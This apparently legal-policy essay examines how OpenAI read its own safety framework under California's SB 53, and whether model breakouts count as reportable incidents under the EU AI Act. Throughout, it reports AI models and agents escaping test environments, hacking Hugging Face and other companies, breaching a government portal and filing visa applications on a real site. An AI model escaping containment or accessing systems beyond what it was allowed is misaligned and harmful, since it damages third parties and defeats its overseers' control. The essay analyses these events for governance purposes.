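When a government agency writes an unclear rule, courts hesitate to punish a company for guessing wrong, because the company had no control over the wording. OpenAI wrote this rule itself, so it could have asked its drafters what they meant and fixed the text at any time without anyone's permission. The fair notice argument that protected General Electric is therefore weakest here.

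A developer that could rely on unclear wording in its own promises would have a reason to write them unclearly. It could publish a promise that sounded demanding, then adopt a modest interpretation when the promise became burdensome. Courts already worry about this when agencies interpret their own regulations, and they give no special weight to an interpretation that seems to have been chosen because it was convenient in a lawsuit.

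The case against reading every unclear phrase in a framework against the developer is that it would discourage detailed promises. A framework contains hundreds of statements about a technology that changes every few months, and some will be badly worded. If each of those could cost the developer up to $1 million on its strictest interpretation, lawyers would cut the document down to the vaguest text the law allows, and the public would know less about what the company does.

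A middle position seems best. A court could start with how an informed outside reader would have understood the framework, since the public is its intended audience under SB 53. The company's private intention would count only if it appeared in the published text or in earlier conduct. OpenAI would then have to show that a careful reader could have found the autonomy condition before the system card announced it. That is harder than showing that the drafters had the condition in mind, but it doesn't hold the company to the strictest reading a critic could devise.

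The note in the system card shows that OpenAI knew of the issue by February 5 and chose to disclose it. It doesn't prove much about what the framework originally meant. A company that had always held the narrow reading would write such a note when it noticed the confusion, and so would one that discovered a problem days before a launch and looked for a way out. Eli Lilly disclosed its reading to an agency that had said it would not review such letters, whereas OpenAI put its reading in a public document that its critics would read closely, and they objected within days.

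OpenAI also chose to explain its framework rather than amend it. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, so the deadline would have been March 7 if the note counted as a material change. If it wasn't a change, the old wording must already have had the narrow meaning, which is OpenAI's position. Amending the text before the release would have removed most of the doubt about later use. But it would not have excused OpenAI staff's earlier use of the model, and it would have looked like OpenAI was weakening its safety rules to launch a product. If OpenAI sincerely thought its rules already had this meaning, it would have seen no reason to amend them.

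OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. But a later version can't settle what the February text required, and a court should be wary of using it that way, because OpenAI would be writing the evidence about its own earlier commitment.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No suit over the release had become public by early December 2026. The lack of a public suit is weak evidence about whether the release broke the law, because the office may still be investigating, or may have decided that a fine of this size did not justify a long case about one sentence. Other developers may treat it as approval anyway, as tax lawyers do when nobody challenges a deal.

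A similar dispute arose in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The framework has a higher threshold, "Critical", which requires safeguards before development can continue. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of the models "looks awfully like" it met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion. In August, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold, and it paused some internal work on that model until it had stronger security controls. The pause shows that OpenAI sometimes accepts serious restrictions under its own rules, but not how it classified the models that had escaped a month earlier.

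### Does a break-in count as a "serious incident"?

OpenAI wrote the unclear terms in its own framework, but legislation determines when a developer must report an incident. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by listing specific harms, including death and serious harm to health. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague, and that industry has complained about this.

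Suppose a model breaks into another company's servers, copies some files, and leaves everything running. Nobody dies or falls ill. The disruption category covers only serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so it excludes a breach that engineers can repair in a week. The category for violations of fundamental rights might apply if the model took personal data, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. But most of the break-ins reported in 2026 did not expose personal data, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

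That leaves serious harm to property. If "property" means physical objects, a break-in that damages only data doesn't count. Even if the word covers data, stealing files may not be serious enough harm, because the owner still has them. The Commission's draft guidance for high-risk AI systems considers how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

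The broad reading rests on the purpose of the reporting duty. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists the duty's first aim as an early warning system that lets authorities spot dangerous patterns. A regulator that hears about escaped models only after one has done permanent damage has no early warning. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models follow the same logic when they list serious cybersecurity breaches among reportable incidents.

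This argument is good but not decisive. The stated aims belong to the separate duty for high-risk systems, although the two duties share a definition. The legislature also defined incidents by the harm they cause, and a judge can't use a law's purpose to add near misses that the legislature left out. A court could cover most break-ins by reading "property" to include computer systems and data, but it would have more trouble covering a case where a model got in and did nothing.

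A provider could also argue that the Act doesn't apply. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers point to an exemption for research and testing. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A model that escapes from a closed test fits neither category well, because it reaches the real world without anyone having planned a real-world test. It would be odd if a provider lost the exemption by openly testing a model on real systems but kept it when the model reached them by accident.

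Two accounts of the Hugging Face hack disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians conclude that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Fischer and Presta think the question remains unclear. Both accounts can be partly right, because a provider that followed the Commission's guidelines would have reported the hack, while one that followed only the words of the definition could have found reasons not to.

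### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office, published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. It handled other incidents differently, as Euractiv revealed on September 18 in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

| Incident | What happened | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Models escaped a test and hacked the company | Yes |
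| RubyGems, a software registry | Agents targeted the registry in May, according to outside researchers | No formal report |
| A German-language website | Agents used the site as an improvised discussion forum | No |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | An agent breached the portal | Not publicly known |

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Independent security researchers had made the incident public four months after it happened. Because OpenAI had reported only what looked like its worst incident, Euractiv suggested the company might be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly.

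That is a fair guess, but the RubyGems case is poor evidence for it. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. If OpenAI is right, it had nothing to report under any reading of the law. Even if the researchers are right, an attempt might not count as a "breach". OpenAI may therefore have stayed silent because of what it believed had happened, without taking any view on what the law means. The German website case is similar, since a nuisance to the site's owner is much less than a serious incident.

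The Australian portal would be a better test. An agent got into a government system without permission. The Commission's guidelines probably cover the event if the breach was serious, but the literal definition probably doesn't. The definition doesn't obviously require the harm to occur in Europe, though its fundamental rights category protects only rights under EU law. The public information is about how OpenAI notified the Australian government. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to do so and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later apologized and accepted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its own investigation.

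Wanting to get the facts straight is a natural but bad reason to delay a report when the law sets a deadline. According to the Taylor Wessing summary of the draft guidance, providers of high-risk systems may file an incomplete report first and finish it later. The Commission has also made clear that a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal explains. A provider in the EU therefore takes on little legal risk by reporting early under a broad reading of its duties. The larger drawbacks are embarrassment and follow-up questions.

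OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own model had gained access to three outside organizations, both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as retold by Constantin. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in October that the office had sent such requests to providers, but did not name them. The requests cover subjects including security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

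None of those subjects depends on what "serious incident" means. The Act separately requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a model that escapes its test environment raises doubts about whether its provider met that duty, even if nobody had to report the escape. OpenAI could win the argument over the definition and still be fined for weak containment. The research exemption therefore matters more, because it would remove both duties.

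### Why California's law missed the same events

California defines a "critical safety incident" more narrowly, and state officials concluded that the Hugging Face hack did not meet its definition. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition or the nearly identical ones in New York's and Illinois's laws.

The hack did not involve theft of model weights, and under the definition, loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. The hack also caused far too little harm to count as an actual catastrophe, even though California counts damage to intangible property.

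The remaining category covers models that deceive their developers, but it excludes behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. The Hugging Face models broke out during an evaluation of their hacking skills. On a narrow reading, the exclusion applies because the test was meant to provoke hacking, so the developer should have expected it. On a broad reading, the exclusion doesn't apply because nobody designed the test to make models escape it. Even then, the state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI itself and that catastrophic risk materially increased. A developer could choose the broad reading at each step, but it would owe a report only if it did so every time.

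Agents from other companies caused incidents that fall even further from SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had found a real State Department form when a practice version failed to load. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications there over several months, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them. Nobody was hurt and the model doesn't seem to have deceived anyone at Anthropic, so SB 53 probably required no report, but Anthropic told the government anyway. By contrast, after Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, Google did not tell the public until nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

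The White House then announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the reporting process, as Hoefer recounts. Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires such reports, so for now a developer that ignored the demand would offend the government without clearly breaking a law. The demand is also broader than any of the statutes. A developer may therefore gain little by reading SB 53 narrowly, since the federal government could want a report of the same incident anyway.

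### Proposals to widen the definition

Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on September 18, 2026, asked for recommendations by November 16 on changing California's AI laws. These were to include a new definition of critical safety incidents, broad enough to cover the losses of control that had recently come to light at large developers. The order also asked about placing independent inspectors inside AI labs, having outsiders verify safety frameworks, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models.

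The order does not itself change any reporting duty, but it may make the existing one harder to enforce. A developer accused of failing to report a 2026 incident can argue that the governor asked for a new definition because the existing one did not cover such cases. Judges usually give little weight to documents like this issued after a law was passed, and lawmakers can rewrite a phrase just to make it clearer. Still, the order would help a developer arguing that it had no fair notice of the broad reading.

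The state's recommendations followed on November 18. Governor Newsom of California cited dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped their test environments, and proposed wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that in December he was planning a further order that would let agencies start implementing new AI laws before the legislature passes them, though only the legislature can change the definition.

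"Loss of control" would need careful wording. The simplest amendment would delete the requirement of death or injury from the existing category. But a company that runs thousands of agents sees small failures of control every day, such as an agent editing a file it was told to leave alone. If every one were reportable, the state's Office of Emergency Services would receive far more reports than it could read. Adding the word "significant" to exclude trivial cases would leave developers interpreting an ambiguous term again.

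Duties tied to observable events avoid most of this ambiguity. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, paraphrases OpenAI's two examples as "breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information". The table applies the current definitions to the incidents of 2026, and also applies the two examples as if they triggered a report.

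| Incident | SB 53 now | AI Act, literal wording | Commission's guidelines | The two examples as triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Australian portal | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| RubyGems, researchers' account | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| RubyGems, OpenAI's account | No | No | No | No |
| Visa applications | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

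These are judgments, since the full facts of the incidents are not public, but the first two rows are fairly safe. Even the simple triggers do not settle the RubyGems case, because the parties disagree about what the agents did. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require a report without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. A company with poor records can truthfully say that it cannot confirm an allegation, and a clearer definition would not help the state disprove that answer.

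### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On August 21, 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack, it asked for a stronger version of the law in a LinkedIn post. It wanted the law to require monitoring during training and evaluation, and better cybersecurity throughout development. The company said it aimed to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry."

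One explanation is that OpenAI was sincere. Its experience with its own models had just shown that serious incidents can happen before release, and a law that mainly covers released products will miss them. A monitoring duty would also remove the advantage that SB 53 gives companies that don't look for incidents. But a developer that found a break-in would still not have to report it unless the state also widened the definition.

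The other explanation is that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of staff, technology and review committees could become a "moat" that protects established companies. OpenAI made nearly the same point to Newsom in 2025, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura's company works on AI control systems and might gain business from stricter rules, which makes his warning a little more credible. He thought both explanations could be true.

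The argument about a moat depends on which companies the new duties would cover. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most start-ups would avoid them unless lawmakers lowered that threshold. The cost would fall on OpenAI's larger rivals. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and since it has already paid for them, it would lose nothing if the law required its rivals to adopt them too.

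A company with sincere worries about safety also has a reason to ask for a law. If it alone reads its duties broadly, it falls behind competitors that read them narrowly. A clear rule that binds everyone lets it be careful without that disadvantage. So OpenAI was not necessarily insincere when it asked for a stricter law in August, or when it interpreted the current one narrowly in September. The request was also well timed, because the company had regulators and investors to reassure.

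### What public evidence can't show about motive

OpenAI read its framework narrowly when a broad reading might have delayed a product. It reported the Hugging Face hack, although it was unclear whether the definition covered it, at a time when it was also disclosing the hack publicly and a report revealed little that was new. These choices are consistent with a company that reads the law broadly only when it has little to lose by doing so.

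A company that honestly thought its model lacked autonomy and that the Hugging Face hack was much worse than the other incidents would leave the same record. So might a third company, whose staff had never agreed on a consistent reading and decided each case as it came up. Outsiders see the decision and a short public explanation, and all three kinds of company would have reasons to write a similar explanation.

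The incidents known to outsiders are also a biased sample. Researchers exposed the RubyGems case, Google's came out after a newspaper asked questions, and companies disclosed some others themselves. Outsiders can't count the incidents that a developer examined and decided not to report, and those are the ones that would show how it interprets its duties. California's records won't help much, because the state will publish only a yearly anonymized summary of the incident reports, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. There are so few frontier developers that even this summary may have to be vague to protect their identities.

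Companies hold better evidence of how they read unclear duties. A legal memo written before an incident would show how the company interpreted a duty before it knew how that reading would affect it. A log of incidents that staff considered but decided not to report would show whether the company applied the same reading to embarrassing cases as to harmless ones. Much of the legal advice is privileged, but the log may not be. The AI Office can request the log, and a provider that supplies a misleading version risks a fine for that alone.
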